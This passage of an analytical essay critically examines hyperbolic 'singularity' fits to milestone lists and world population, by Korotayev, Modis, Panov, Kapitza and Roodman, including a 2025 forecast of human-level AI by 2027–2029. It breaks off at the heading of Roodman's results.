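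In his 2018 re-analysis, Korotayev applied Panov's step to Modis's dates. He assigned each rate to the year in which its gap begins, and looked for the singularity date that let a power law fit the rates best. Then he did the same with Panov's list. With t as the calendar year, the results were

Modis–Kurzweil: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989

Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

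Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, which leaves an ordinary hyperbola in which the rate of milestones is about 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity date. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, milestones come ten times as often. The rate is about one per million years two million years before the singularity date, one per millennium two thousand years before it, and one per century two hundred years before it.

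Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential. Korotayev objects that an exponential curve has no singularity, and he also tested one on Modis's data. An exponential is a straight line when time is plotted on an ordinary scale and the rate on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten, but Modis's points bend sharply upwards. The best-fitting exponential has an R² of only 0.28. It implies that milestones should now arrive about once every 140,000 years, but the list has three in the last century.

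Kurzweil's word is correct in one sense, however. The gaps in these lists shrink by a roughly constant ratio from one milestone to the next, so they fall exponentially if one counts milestones instead of years. Modis's exponential forecast works this way. It put the milestones after 1995 in 2008, 2015 and 2018, according to Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which makes the gaps 13, 7 and 3 years. If they went on halving, infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2021. A series that is exponential in the number of milestones is therefore hyperbolic in time, and has a singularity.

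### Why the agreement impressed Korotayev

Korotayev had many complaints about the choice, descriptions and dates of the milestones in both lists, and he expected most historians to share them. He changed his mind when two such different lists produced nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov had not known of each other's work, and Panov read Modis's article only in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

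Their sources did not overlap either. Modis used only works in English. Of the 30 works that Panov cited in 2005, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western works, and three were in English. Panov also published an English version of his paper, with extra references that included articles in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had used too. Korotayev took Panov's dates from the Russian version to avoid this overlap. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit the equation that Korotayev used, so Korotayev could rule out that they had adjusted their dates to suit it.

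This is good evidence that the two men did not copy each other, but weaker evidence that they made independent observations. Books in Russian and English describe the same fossils and inventions, and textbooks in both languages treat the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution as turning points. Both men also wrote shortly after 2000 and ended their lists in the 1990s.

Korotayev gives more weight to the resemblance to von Foerster's equation for population, which has nearly the same exponent and singularity date. He treats the closeness of the three dates as largely coincidence. He was most struck that all three exponents were almost exactly 1. He also had some reason to expect a hyperbola for the period before humans, because he and the biologist Alexander Markov had earlier found that the diversity of marine life grew hyperbolically.

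### The link to population

The resemblance is less direct than it seems. In von Foerster's equation the hyperbola describes the size of the population, whereas in the milestone equations it describes a rate. If n is the number of milestones so far, which Korotayev treats as an index of complexity, the rate is dn/dt. Complexity itself grows much more slowly, as a logarithm:

n = A − C × ln(t* − t)

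Here A and C are constants. Somebody has to explain why the number of people should behave like the speed at which milestones arrive.

Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, proposed an explanation for the human part of Panov's list. He found that world population grew by about the same factor between each pair of revolutions. The average was between 2.5 and 2.8, and the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor each time. If we call this factor α (alpha), population after n revolutions is

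N = k × α^n

where k is a constant. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (ln N − ln k)/ln α

Population also follows the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t). Putting this in place of N and differentiating yields

dn/dt = (1/ln α) × 1/(t* − t)

The milestone rate is therefore proportional to population. Korotayev connects this with the feedback between population and technology, and treats the milestones as the major technological breakthroughs in that process. Using Kremer's population figures, he finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the milestone rate in Panov's list. For the technological turning points that Grinin and colleagues selected, the correlation is 0.992 over the period from 8000 BCE to 1950.

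These correlations are less informative than they look. Korotayev calculates the first on ordinary scales, where the values for 1950 and the nineteenth century far exceed all the others, so a few recent points almost determine the result. Fomin's finding also adds little to the two hyperbolas. On a hyperbola, population grows by a factor of 2.67 whenever the time left before t* shrinks by a factor of 2.67. So if the time left shrinks by that factor from each milestone to the next, and both curves end at about the same date, population must grow by about the same factor between milestones.

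The mechanism also cannot explain the older part of the list. Kremer's population figures start at one million BCE, and eight of the 19 rates in Panov's series are for earlier periods. The gap between the first cells and the oxygen crisis came long before any human inventors, yet the same curve passes through it. Either some other process happened to produce the same acceleration before humans existed, or the shape of the curve has a simpler cause.

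### An exponent of 1 comes from shrinking gaps

Panov's own formula shows what that cause could be. He described the date of milestone n as

t_n = t* − T/α^n

where T is the length of the whole period, about 4 billion years, and α is the factor by which each gap is shorter than the one before. For his list α is 2.67. Suppose that some list follows this rule exactly, and write x for the time remaining before t* at one of its milestones. At the next milestone the remaining time is x/α, so the gap between them is

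gap = x − x/α = x × (α − 1)/α

One divided by the gap gives the rate:

rate = [α/(α − 1)] × 1/x

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1, whatever α is and whatever the milestones are. The exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 therefore show only that the gaps in both lists shrink by a roughly constant ratio, and are not separate evidence of a law of evolution.

The constant in the numerator has no deeper meaning either, since it depends on how finely the compiler divides history. If each gap is half as long as the previous one, α is 2 and the constant is 2. Removing every other milestone raises α to 4 and lowers the constant to 4/3, but leaves the exponent and t* unchanged. This explains how Modis and Panov could choose different events and obtain the same kind of curve. Grinin and colleagues list almost twice as many milestones since the start of farming as Panov does, and their α is about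 1.65, close to the square root of Panov's, as expected from dividing the same period more finely.

For Panov's α of 2.67, the formula gives a constant of 1.60. Refitting his list with t* at 2027 and an exponent of exactly 1 gives about 1.67. Korotayev does not report this value, but he mentions Fomin's finding that the constant falls to nearly 1 if one assigns each rate to the middle of its gap instead of the beginning.

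### Why R² is so high

The equation misses the rates in Modis's list by about 20 per cent on average, even though its R² of 0.999 suggests that it predicts each milestone almost perfectly. R² compares the size of the misses with the total spread of the data, and Modis's rates run from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. That is a range of more than a hundred million to one, or eight powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. If the equation typically missed by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.985, and if it typically missed by a factor of three, R² would be 0.96. These figures, like the others below for which no source is named, are new calculations from the published dates.

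The graph also uses the same dates on both axes. The horizontal axis shows the time from a milestone to t*, and the vertical axis shows one divided by the time from that milestone to the next. The gap to the next milestone is part of the time to t*, and in Modis's list it is usually about half of that time. A milestone a billion years ago can be followed by a gap of hundreds of millions of years, but the gap after one in 1900 can be at most 95 years, because the list ends in 1995. The two axes would therefore be closely related even if the milestones had no pattern.

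This effect is strong enough to appear even in random dates that have nothing to do with evolution. If someone scatters 27 dates at random along a logarithmic time scale from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago and calculates the rates in the same way, the exponent will usually be near 1 and R² will be around 0.97.

Modis's list is still much more regular than a random list would be. A typical rate in his list differs from the curve by 20 per cent, compared with a factor of nearly three in a random one. So chance cannot account for the regularity, which could come from history or from the way he chose and grouped the events.

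### What fixes the date

Most of the milestones don't help determine whether the singularity falls in 2029 or 2129, because a century makes no visible difference for an event that happened a billion years ago. We can see this by using Korotayev's equation with an exponent of 1 to calculate the singularity date that each milestone would imply by itself. That date is the milestone's own date plus 2.054 times the gap to the next milestone.

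| Milestone in Modis's list | Gap that follows (years) | Singularity date from this milestone alone |
|---|---|---|
| First flowering plants | 84.4 million | 34 million years from now |
| Rock art | 16,600 | About 300 CE |
| Farming | 6,093 | About 3500 |
| Renaissance and printing | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, cars and aircraft | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy | 45 | 2042 |

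Only the last few milestones consistently give singularity dates in the right millennium. The date of 2029 is a compromise among those dates, and the earlier milestones, which span billions of years, have almost no effect on it.

Changing the singularity date, t*, barely changes R². The next table shows refits of the equation to Modis's list for different values of t*, with the exponent and constant re-estimated each time.

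| Singularity date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9988 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 |
| 2200 | 0.9973 |

The year 2029 fits best, but 2050 fits almost as well, and even 2200 gives an R² that would be high by the standards of most social science. If the errors in the fit are random and independent, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent range of about 2005 to 2070. The true uncertainty is larger, because this range assumes that the list contains the right milestones. Removing the Internet and the human genome moves the best-fitting date to about 2005, while removing only the 1950 milestone moves it to about 2085. In both cases R² remains close to 0.999.

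The published dates from Panov's list show the same instability, spanning 60 years. Panov chose the t* that made his formula for the dates fit best, and obtained 2004, one year after he presented the work. Korotayev's regression on the rates gives 2027 for the same milestones. Korotayev (2017) also reports, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, that Panov's method gives 2064 when the list starts with the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, instead of the origin of life. The two-year difference between Panov's date and Modis's in the 2018 fits is much smaller than the uncertainty in either date.

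### Choosing the milestones

Modis's method requires the milestones to be equally important, but nobody has a scale for comparing the importance of the origin of multicellular life with that of the Internet. Whoever compiles the list has to decide which events to include and which to combine. These decisions change the gaps between milestones, because splitting one milestone into two creates a short gap and merging two creates a long one.

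Sagan's dates, which Kurzweil also used in a chart, show how much the grouping of events matters. They put the origin of the solar system at 4.6 billion years ago, the formation of the Earth at 4.4 billion, the origin of life at 4 billion and the oldest known rocks at 3.7 billion. Modis combines these four events, which span 900 million years, into a single milestone at 4 billion years ago. Had he kept them separate, the gaps would have been 200 to 400 million years, and the rate in that period would have been five to eleven times the rate on his curve. At the other end of the list, he treats 1950 and 1995 as separate milestones, though they are only 45 years apart. He may have good reasons for both choices, but the smooth acceleration depends on them.

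People may make such choices without noticing. The Weber–Fechner law in psychology holds, roughly, that a difference is easier to notice when it is large relative to the things being compared. Fifty years seem a long time between 1900 and 1950, but a short time in the Stone Age. A historian who judges dates this way will choose events at roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale, counted back from his own lifetime. We also know far more about recent events, so it is easier to find ones that are close together. The events on the resulting list will get closer together towards the present, and the list's singularity date will fall soon after the historian writes, whatever actually happened in the past.

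In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that the hyperbolas in these two lists come mainly from a real acceleration of evolution on Earth. The link with population supports his argument because population estimates do not depend on which events people find memorable. Population growth accelerated until the twentieth century, so we would expect major inventions to have become more frequent too.

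The agreement between the singularity dates from population data and milestone lists supports acceleration in human history more than it supports the fitted equation. The population curve has a singularity in the 2020s because of how population grew. A list compiled around 2000 and biased toward recent events would also give a singularity date in the early twenty-first century, because that is when its compiler lived. The two dates can therefore agree even if the milestones provide no information about when a singularity would occur.

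Older lists offer a way to separate the two explanations. If the pattern comes from perception, later compilers should get later singularity dates, whereas the date of a real singularity should stay the same. The little evidence available is mixed. According to Korotayev, the historian Henry Adams made the earliest attempt of this kind in 1909. One version of his calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, and the other gave 2025. In 2001 the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko published a date of 1981, which was already two decades in the past. A modern fit to nineteenth-century lists, using the same method for all of them, would be a much better test.

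Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, also contrast the slowing development of matter into galaxies, stars and planets with the accelerating development of life and civilization. A preference for recent events would not crowd milestones into the most distant period, so that preference cannot explain every such list. But physicists usually date early cosmic events forwards from the Big Bang, also on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown may partly reflect that choice of starting point and scale, just as an acceleration towards the present may reflect the historian's choice.

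### New milestones

A stricter test is whether new milestones appear when predicted. Modis applied this test in his update, about twenty years after the original article. He found no event of the required importance in 2008, 2015 or 2018, and concluded that the exponential version of his forecast had failed. His logistic version, in which the pace of change has already peaked, put the next milestone around 2033.

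The result counts against continued acceleration, but it depends on Modis's judgement of what qualifies as a milestone. A defender of the exponential forecast could count the smartphone, which spread rapidly after 2007, as the milestone of 2008. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) revises his list to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He adds artificial intelligence as the latest, considers it about as important as the Internet, and now expects the next milestone around 2050–2052. In the update, he had suggested that the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of advances that included AI. If AI already counts, that milestone came years early, and the forecast dates have changed along with the list.

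*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) also fits milestones from fire to AI to the slope of a logistic curve. That slope rises to a peak and then falls, and before the peak it can look very much like a hyperbola. The two have different implications for the years after the last milestones, where the lists have the fewest entries and their compilers have the most freedom to decide what belongs.

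## Two readings of the fitted date: the end of acceleration, or a new stage of history

Almost nobody who fits these curves expects an infinite number of people or inventions. Some read the fitted date as a sign that a long acceleration is ending, while others expect human life to be transformed at about that time. Korotayev has published work supporting both readings. In 2018 he saw no reason to expect technology to speed up enormously near the singularity date, but in 2025 he co-wrote an article that puts the probability of human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029 close to one.

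### A turning point that came early

Taken literally, von Foerster's equation requires population growth to speed up by several orders of magnitude before November 2026. Korotayev saw no grounds for expecting this. World population began to diverge from the hyperbola in the early 1970s, and its path has since looked more and more like the upper half of a logistic curve. In his view, von Foerster had discovered a real turning point in human history, but it began several decades before the fitted date. Since the milestone rate had followed the same kind of curve as population, Korotayev thinks it also turned before its fitted date. He dates the change to about 1973 for both population and GWP, and draws the same conclusion about evolution as a whole in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020).

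Slower population growth does not by itself imply slower technological change. In Korotayev's account, the milestone rate is proportional to population, which has more than doubled since 1970 even though its percentage growth has fallen. Combined, his two equations imply that the 3.7 billion people of 1970 should have produced a milestone about every 29 years, and that 8 billion people should produce one about every 13 years. If population levelled off at 10 billion, milestones would arrive about every 11 years. The pace of change would then hold steady, and it would fall only if each person contributed less than before.

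David LePoire, who has edited several books on Big History with Korotayev, gives reasons why acceleration might end. As Korotayev reports them, energy is becoming more expensive, natural resources are limited, physicists are making fewer fundamental discoveries, and societies have to spend more on maintaining their environment. LePoire expects change to continue without accelerating. He points out that at the inflection point of a logistic learning curve, half of all discoveries are still to come. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilization) and therefore expects three more. His reasons are plausible, but the forecast of three more phases depends on the curve being symmetrical and on our being exactly halfway along it.

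Modis reaches a similar view from his logistic curve. He thinks the pace of change peaked around 2000, so the gaps between milestones should now be lengthening. Grinchenko also describes the years since his date, 1981, as a period of slowing, but that date had already passed when he wrote, so he could hardly have read it as the start of an explosion.

Sergey Malkov's *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution* (2020) proposes a mechanism that would produce such turning points repeatedly. A revolutionary innovation opens up a new ecological niche. While the niche is filling, strong positive feedback makes growth hyperbolic. Then something checks the growth, and the system settles into a new state and develops slowly until the next breakthrough. On this account, the singularity date marks the end of a transition, and a slowdown is compatible with a new stage of history because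 one follows the other. But history then becomes a series of separate hyperbolas, one for each great innovation, which weakens the case for drawing a single curve through four billion years.

### Kapitza's equation

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza turned the population hyperbola into a levelling curve by adding one constant. On the pure hyperbola, the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = C/(t* − t)²

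which becomes infinite at t*. Kapitza's version is

dN/dt = C/[(T₁ − t)² + τ²]

Here T₁ is the year in which the yearly gain is largest, and τ (tau) is a fixed number of years. Long before T₁, the square of τ is tiny compared with the square of the time remaining, so the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic. Near T₁, the added term keeps the denominator above zero, and the yearly gain reaches a maximum of C/τ². After T₁ the gain shrinks again, as a mirror image of its rise. Integrating the equation gives

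N = K² arccot[(T₁ − t)/τ], where K² = C/τ

The function arccot (the inverse of the cotangent) rises from 0 to π as time passes, so the population approaches a limit of πK².

*The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences, 2025) gives C as 163 billion, T₁ as 1995 and τ as 45 years, which puts the limit at about 11.4 billion people. The next table compares this curve with the simplified hyperbola, which has its singularity in 2027. The estimates up to 1970 are Kremer's, and the one for 2020 is from the United Nations.

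| Year | Hyperbola (millions) | Kapitza's curve (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 209 | 163 | 265 |
| 1500 | 408 | 328 | 425 |
| 1900 | 1,693 | 1,598 | 1,625 |
| 1970 | 3,772 | 3,842 | 3,693 |
| 2020 | 30,714 | 7,505 | about 7,800 |
| 2100 | none | 9,885 | – |

Kapitza's curve fits worse than the hyperbola in 1000 and 1500, about equally well in 1900 and 1970, and far better in 2020. It also describes the turn only roughly. According to Akaev and his co-authors, growth peaked at 2.2 per cent a year in 1962–1963, but with their constants, Kapitza's curve puts the peak at 1.6 per cent in about 1976.

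The two curves are close together in 1900 and 1970, although one has its critical date in 2027 and the other in 1995. If Kapitza is right, fitting a pure hyperbola to the years before 1970 gives a date about three decades after the turning point. That would be consistent with Korotayev's claim that the turn comes early, and it would mean that nothing in particular needs to happen in 2027.

Kapitza explained the turn by what he called the demographic imperative. He treated humanity as one connected system whose growth depends only on the number of people and the knowledge they pass to one another. In his account, growth slowed because the system had reached the limit of how fast it could grow. He did not think shortages of food, land or energy had caused the slowdown, because incomes were still rising at the time. Kremer's simple model, by contrast, needs Malthus's limit on food to produce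 hyperbolic growth. But Kapitza's formula mainly describes the turn. Its constant τ makes the curve bend but does not explain why parents began to have fewer children.

### Education and the birth rate

Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Khaltourina offer such an explanation in their macromodels. Rising surplus first lowers the death rate, as in the two-equation model of population and surplus. It also pays for schools, and educated women tend to marry later and have fewer children. Let L be the share of adults who can read, from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the extended model changes the population equation and adds one for literacy:

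dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

As before, N is population, S is the surplus per person, and a and c are constants. The new factor in the first equation, 1 − L, is the share of adults who cannot read. It is close to 1 when hardly any adults can read, so population grows as it did in the older model, and it falls to zero when all of them can, which stops growth.

The second equation is logistic. The factor S makes literacy spread faster when a society has more to spend, and L reflects the need for literate people to teach others. The last factor slows the spread as fewer people remain to be taught.

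The model rules out an infinite population, which one can show in two lines. Dividing the first equation by the second removes S and 1 − L:

dN/dL = (a/c) × N/L

The solution is

N = N_max × L^(a/c)

where N_max is the population when everyone can read. Literacy cannot exceed 1, so population cannot exceed N_max. If a and c happen to be equal, for example, a world in which half of all adults can read can at most double its population.

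Income growth does not slow when population stops growing if surplus still follows the earlier equation, dS/dt = bNS. The percentage growth rate of surplus is then bN, which rises as long as population does and stays constant afterward, so the economy moves from hyperbolic to exponential growth. Schooling alone can stop population growth, but a long-run slowdown in technological progress requires the separate assumption that ideas become harder to find, which means that φ is below 1 in Kremer's general research equation.

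The education model has an advantage over Kapitza's formula because researchers can test its mechanism country by country. Its obvious defect is that population can level off but never fall, because 1 − L is never negative. Literacy also can't explain why birth rates keep dropping in countries where almost everybody can already read.

### Forecasts of a transformation

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It extends the exponential pattern of Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, to every process that information technology drives. According to the summary in the Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences article, he expects human-level AI in 2029 and a superintelligence in 2045, by which time people will have merged with their machines. Steady exponential progress is enough for this forecast, which does not require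 a sudden intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described.

Kurzweil's 2029, like his 2045, marks a level of performance and is not an estimate of t*, although Korotayev's fit to the milestones in Kurzweil's book happens to give 2029 too. Korotayev notes that Kurzweil also gave 2029, in a forecast reported in 2016, as the year people would become immortal.

Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian writer on Big History, took the hyperbola as a forecast. In 2017 he wrote that around the middle of the twenty-first century "the hyperbole turns into a vertical", as the speed of evolution tends to infinity and the gaps between turning points vanish. He expected a change more profound than the invention of farming or the rise of modern industry. As support, he cited what he believed were independent extrapolations of the same curve by Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks.

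Korotayev checked this claim and rejected most of it. Snooks had not calculated a singularity, and Kurzweil thought the acceleration was exponential. Panov had calculated one, but its date, 2004, had already passed, and he had since begun to study the slowing of scientific and technological growth. Only one calculation therefore supported the nearly unanimous result that Nazaretyan had reported.

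Grinin and colleagues expect the acceleration to resume before it ends. They divide the history of technology into four "production principles": hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and the present scientific-cybernetic one. Each goes through a cycle of six phases, from the first appearance of a new way of producing things to the emergence of elements of its successor. The relative lengths of the phases were roughly the same in all three completed cycles, so Grinin and colleagues use those ratios to date the rest of the fourth.

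On this timetable, the Cybernetic Revolution began in 1950 and will last until the 2060s or 2070s. The apparent slowdown since the 1970s is a fluctuation within a long cycle. Technological progress accelerates strongly again after the 2030s, then slows in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries, around the fitted singularity date. Grinin and colleagues expect global population ageing to contribute to both changes, first by speeding up technological progress and altering its direction in the coming decades, and later by slowing it as society grows older.

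This is still an inflection-point reading, since they treat the singularity as a sign that acceleration is running out and only move the turn by about a century. Korotayev is one of them, yet his 2018 article cites the slowdown since the 1970s as evidence that the turn has already happened. The two interpretations of the same decades cannot both be right. The later forecast also relies on ratios from only three cycles, and the same researchers decided where each cycle's phases begin and end.

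### The 2025 article

Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev begin with recent progress in AI, mentioning ChatGPT, OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese rival. They then cite forecasts by three people who run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects human-level AI by 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that in 2025–2027 developers could build an AI cleverer than almost all people in almost all fields. Elon Musk considered it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person by the end of 2025. All three have inside knowledge and a commercial interest in such forecasts.

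The article next asks whether the arrival of such a machine would justify talk of a new era in human evolution. Its answer relies on the milestone fits, in which evolution has long been accelerating towards singularity points in 2027 and 2029. The article also gives these years as the likely dates of human-level AI. The three find the match striking and conclude that a singular era in global evolution will begin in those years.

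In the body of their article, Akaev and colleagues use the coincidence of the dates to argue that human-level AI would be a turning point in evolution. In the abstract, they also use it to argue that the AI will arrive on time, with a probability close to one. The second claim is much stronger, and the article does not calculate a probability from the fitted dates.

After 2027–2029 they expect a "bifurcation time", a term from the Soviet scientist Nikita Moiseev for a period in which the path of evolution forks. It lasts from human-level AI to a superintelligence that can reproduce and improve itself. They give it 15 to 20 years, partly because Kurzweil's two dates are 16 years apart. Some experts think this step could take months or even weeks, but the article argues that better programs would not be enough, because a self-reproducing AI would also need fully automated factories for chips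 and sensors, with their own supplies. It does not expect such factories before the mid-2030s. If people keep control during this period, they lead a partnership with AI and civilization continues to progress. If AI becomes a competitor that pushes people out of work and social life, humanity declines.

The article also forecasts that world population will peak at 8.73 billion in 2050 and fall to 7.9 billion by 2100. It assumes that information drives history and that whoever produces it most efficiently has the advantage, so the world will need fewer people as machines take over that work. As evidence, Akaev and his co-authors say that actual population has been below Kapitza's curve since the 1980s, when machines began to replace people in producing information. But with the constants they print, the curve gives 7.5 billion for 2020, which is below the actual population, so there is no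 shortfall for machines to explain.

Another of their fits counts against an approaching explosion. They fit a curve of Kapitza's type to the rate at which new inventions and discoveries appear in a database that runs to 2020. The constants published in the Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences are 1854 for the critical year and 69 years for τ, with an R² of 0.95. On this curve, the rate of invention rose fastest in 1854 and had reached about 87 per cent of its ceiling by 2020. Like the milestone lists, the database depends on which inventions its compilers considered important, but if it is accurate, the rate of invention has been levelling off for a long time.

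### What changed between 2018 and 2025

Korotayev continued to predict a slowdown. The 2025 article repeats that technology will not accelerate as Kurzweil predicts, and that the pace of global evolution will fall in the long run after 2027–2029. It also repeats that the trend in evolution began to change at about the same time as the trend in population. *Complexity in Universal Evolution*, a 2026 volume by LePoire, Grinin and Korotayev, still includes a model of accelerating complexity on Earth.

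In 2018, Korotayev treated 2027–2029 as the point towards which a trend had been heading before it changed course. The 2025 article presents it as the beginning of an era, to be followed by a decision about the future of humanity. In 2018 Korotayev also attributed the similarity of the fitted dates largely to coincidence, whereas the 2025 article takes their match with AI forecasts as grounds for near certainty. It offers no new fit to justify this and uses the 2018 equations unchanged. The new material is the progress of AI and the forecasts of its developers.

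The two positions are partly compatible. A very important change can still happen while the overall pace of change slows, so human-level AI could be a milestone in a series whose gaps are getting longer. Malkov's account, in which growth slows as a system enters a new state, would also allow both. The timing is harder to defend. If evolution left its hyperbola in the 1970s or 1980s, it is no longer on the curve that leads to 2027 or 2029, and the model is no reason to expect anything in those years. World population has the same fitted date, and the article doesn't predict a demographic event then.

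### Whether matching dates are evidence

The match looks less impressive beside the other dates that the same methods have produced.

| Who | What they used | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | Stages of evolution | 1981 |
| Panov | His own milestones | 2004 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | GWP | 2005 |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | World population | 2026 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
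| Korotayev | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Grinin and colleagues | Phases of technology | 2106 |

The dates span 125 years, though some agree closely. According to Korotayev, for example, Taagepera had already found in 1976, using the figures then available, that the curve for world output reached a singularity in 2005. If experts had expected human-level AI in 2005, the match between those two dates would have looked just as striking. The 2025 article compares the AI forecasts with the two milestone fits and the population curve but leaves out 2106, the only date in the table that comes from a list made up purely of technological changes.

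Even a perfect match would not be informative by itself. Evidence should raise our confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2029 a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, they would need evidence that is 76 times as likely if the AI arrives by then as if it arrives later. But the fitted dates come from population estimates up to 1958 and milestone lists that end in the 1990s, so they would be the same whether human-level AI arrived in 2028 or in 2060. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the chance stays at about 20 per cent.

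The fitted date might carry some information about such machines if the process that produced the hyperbola also determined when people could build them. Akaev and his co-authors suggest such a link when they argue that humanity's problems grew so complex that people needed first computers and then AI to handle them. However, the equations have no variable for machine intelligence, and the argument includes no threshold of complexity at which AI reaches the human level. Without one, the argument cannot connect the growth of complexity to 2027 or any other year.

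## The case that explosive growth is still possible: Roodman's model of world output

Korotayev thinks the long acceleration is ending. David Roodman, a researcher from outside cliodynamics, studied the same question with stricter statistics and was less sure. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted a model to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

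Roodman contrasts two ways of forecasting. One, the inside view, is to reason from the particulars of the case. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent by 2100, and income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, so world growth of 2.5 per cent or less looks likely. The other, the outside view, is to consider how often similar things have happened before. The growth rate has risen enormously over the past twelve thousand years, so by this reasoning another large change is less far-fetched.

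Roodman posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026, but it is dated 15 June 2020 and its data end in 2019, so the fit excludes the pandemic and the years after it. Its main results match those in the abstract of Roodman's earlier draft. The new abstract opens with the inside and outside views instead of a list of questions about the human past.

### Why the errors need a model

A curve's fit to data is informative only if the model also specifies how large the errors should be and how they arise. Otherwise, any curve can be said to fit any data, because every discrepancy can be counted as error. Roodman complains that most recent hyperbolic fits, including Korotayev's, lack this specification. The researchers solved the growth equation and plotted the resulting curve over the estimates, without describing their method precisely and apparently without standard errors. Von Foerster and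 his colleagues did give a margin of error, but least squares treats errors as independent, whereas in a system whose growth depends on its size, a shock at one time affects everything that comes later.

The growth equation shows why. Roodman writes it as

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is GWP, s sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. As before, B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 strictly hyperbolic growth. In between, the growth rate rises less than in proportion to output. At 0.55, doubling output raises it by 46 per cent, and output has to grow about three and a half times before the growth rate doubles. For any B above 0 the solution is

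y = [sB(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

and putting this back into the first equation gives the time left before the singularity date:

t* − t = 1/(B × growth rate)

An economy with B at 0.55 that is growing by 1 per cent a year has about 180 years left.

Suppose a plague destroys a third of output. In an exponential economy the growth rate doesn't change, so the plague sets the economy back by the same number of years whenever it strikes. With B at 0.55, the smaller economy also grows a fifth more slowly, and the time left before the explosion rises by a quarter. A plague 8,000 years before t* delays the explosion by 2,000 years, and one a century before t* delays it by 25. A lucky invention has the opposite effect. Small early accidents can therefore shift the date of the explosion by thousands of years, and adding an error term to a finished curve doesn't capture this.

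Kremer came closer, because he used the population at the start of each period to explain growth during that period. But he attached one error to each period, whatever its length. A ten-year gap can be treated as one step with one error, or as two five-year steps with an error each, where the first error changes the starting size for the second step. The two treatments imply different ranges of outcomes for the same decade, so they cannot both be right. This matters for GWP because the first two estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

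### From one path to a range of histories

Roodman's solution is to let chance act at every instant. He uses stochastic calculus, the branch of mathematics that adds random movement to ordinary calculus, which financial economists use to price options. His equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW

The first term in brackets is the growth equation again, multiplied by output. The next term, with δ (delta) usually below zero, is a steady loss, as when people forget skills or buildings decay. In the last term, dW is a random push, equally likely to be up or down and independent of earlier pushes, and σ (sigma) sets its strength. Because the rule applies to infinitely short steps, it gives consistent answers for gaps of nine years and 5,000 years.

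The loss term creates a threshold size. Without random shocks, an economy that starts below it loses more than it gains and shrinks forever, while one that starts above it eventually explodes. With shocks, either outcome is possible from any starting point, although a large economy is very unlikely to fall back.

Roodman chose the power of Y in the random term for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−B) then turns the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951. Without losses or shocks, X falls in a straight line to zero at t*. Shocks make X fluctuate as it falls, so it reaches zero at a different date in each history. Feller's equation has an exact formula for the probability distribution of X at any later time, given its current value.

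That formula makes estimation possible. For each GWP estimate in the series, Roodman calculates how probable it was given the one before, and he searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole sequence most probable. He gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the modern ones. To test the method, he generated artificial histories with a B of 0.552 and tried to recover that value from the data. His estimates were typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. The simulations assume that Roodman's equation is true, so they show that his method is more precise if the equation holds, but they don't show that history follows it.

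In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account, Roodman (2020) uses the fitted equation to simulate twenty histories, each starting from the estimated GWP of 10,000 BCE, 1.6 billion dollars. Output accelerates in all of them, with setbacks that he compares to the Black Death, but one explodes by 3000 BCE while others still have not by 5000 CE. He then runs 10,000 histories, varying the constants slightly each time to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, and ranks their outputs at each date. The 40th percentile, for example, is the level that 40 per cent of the histories fall below.

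### The results

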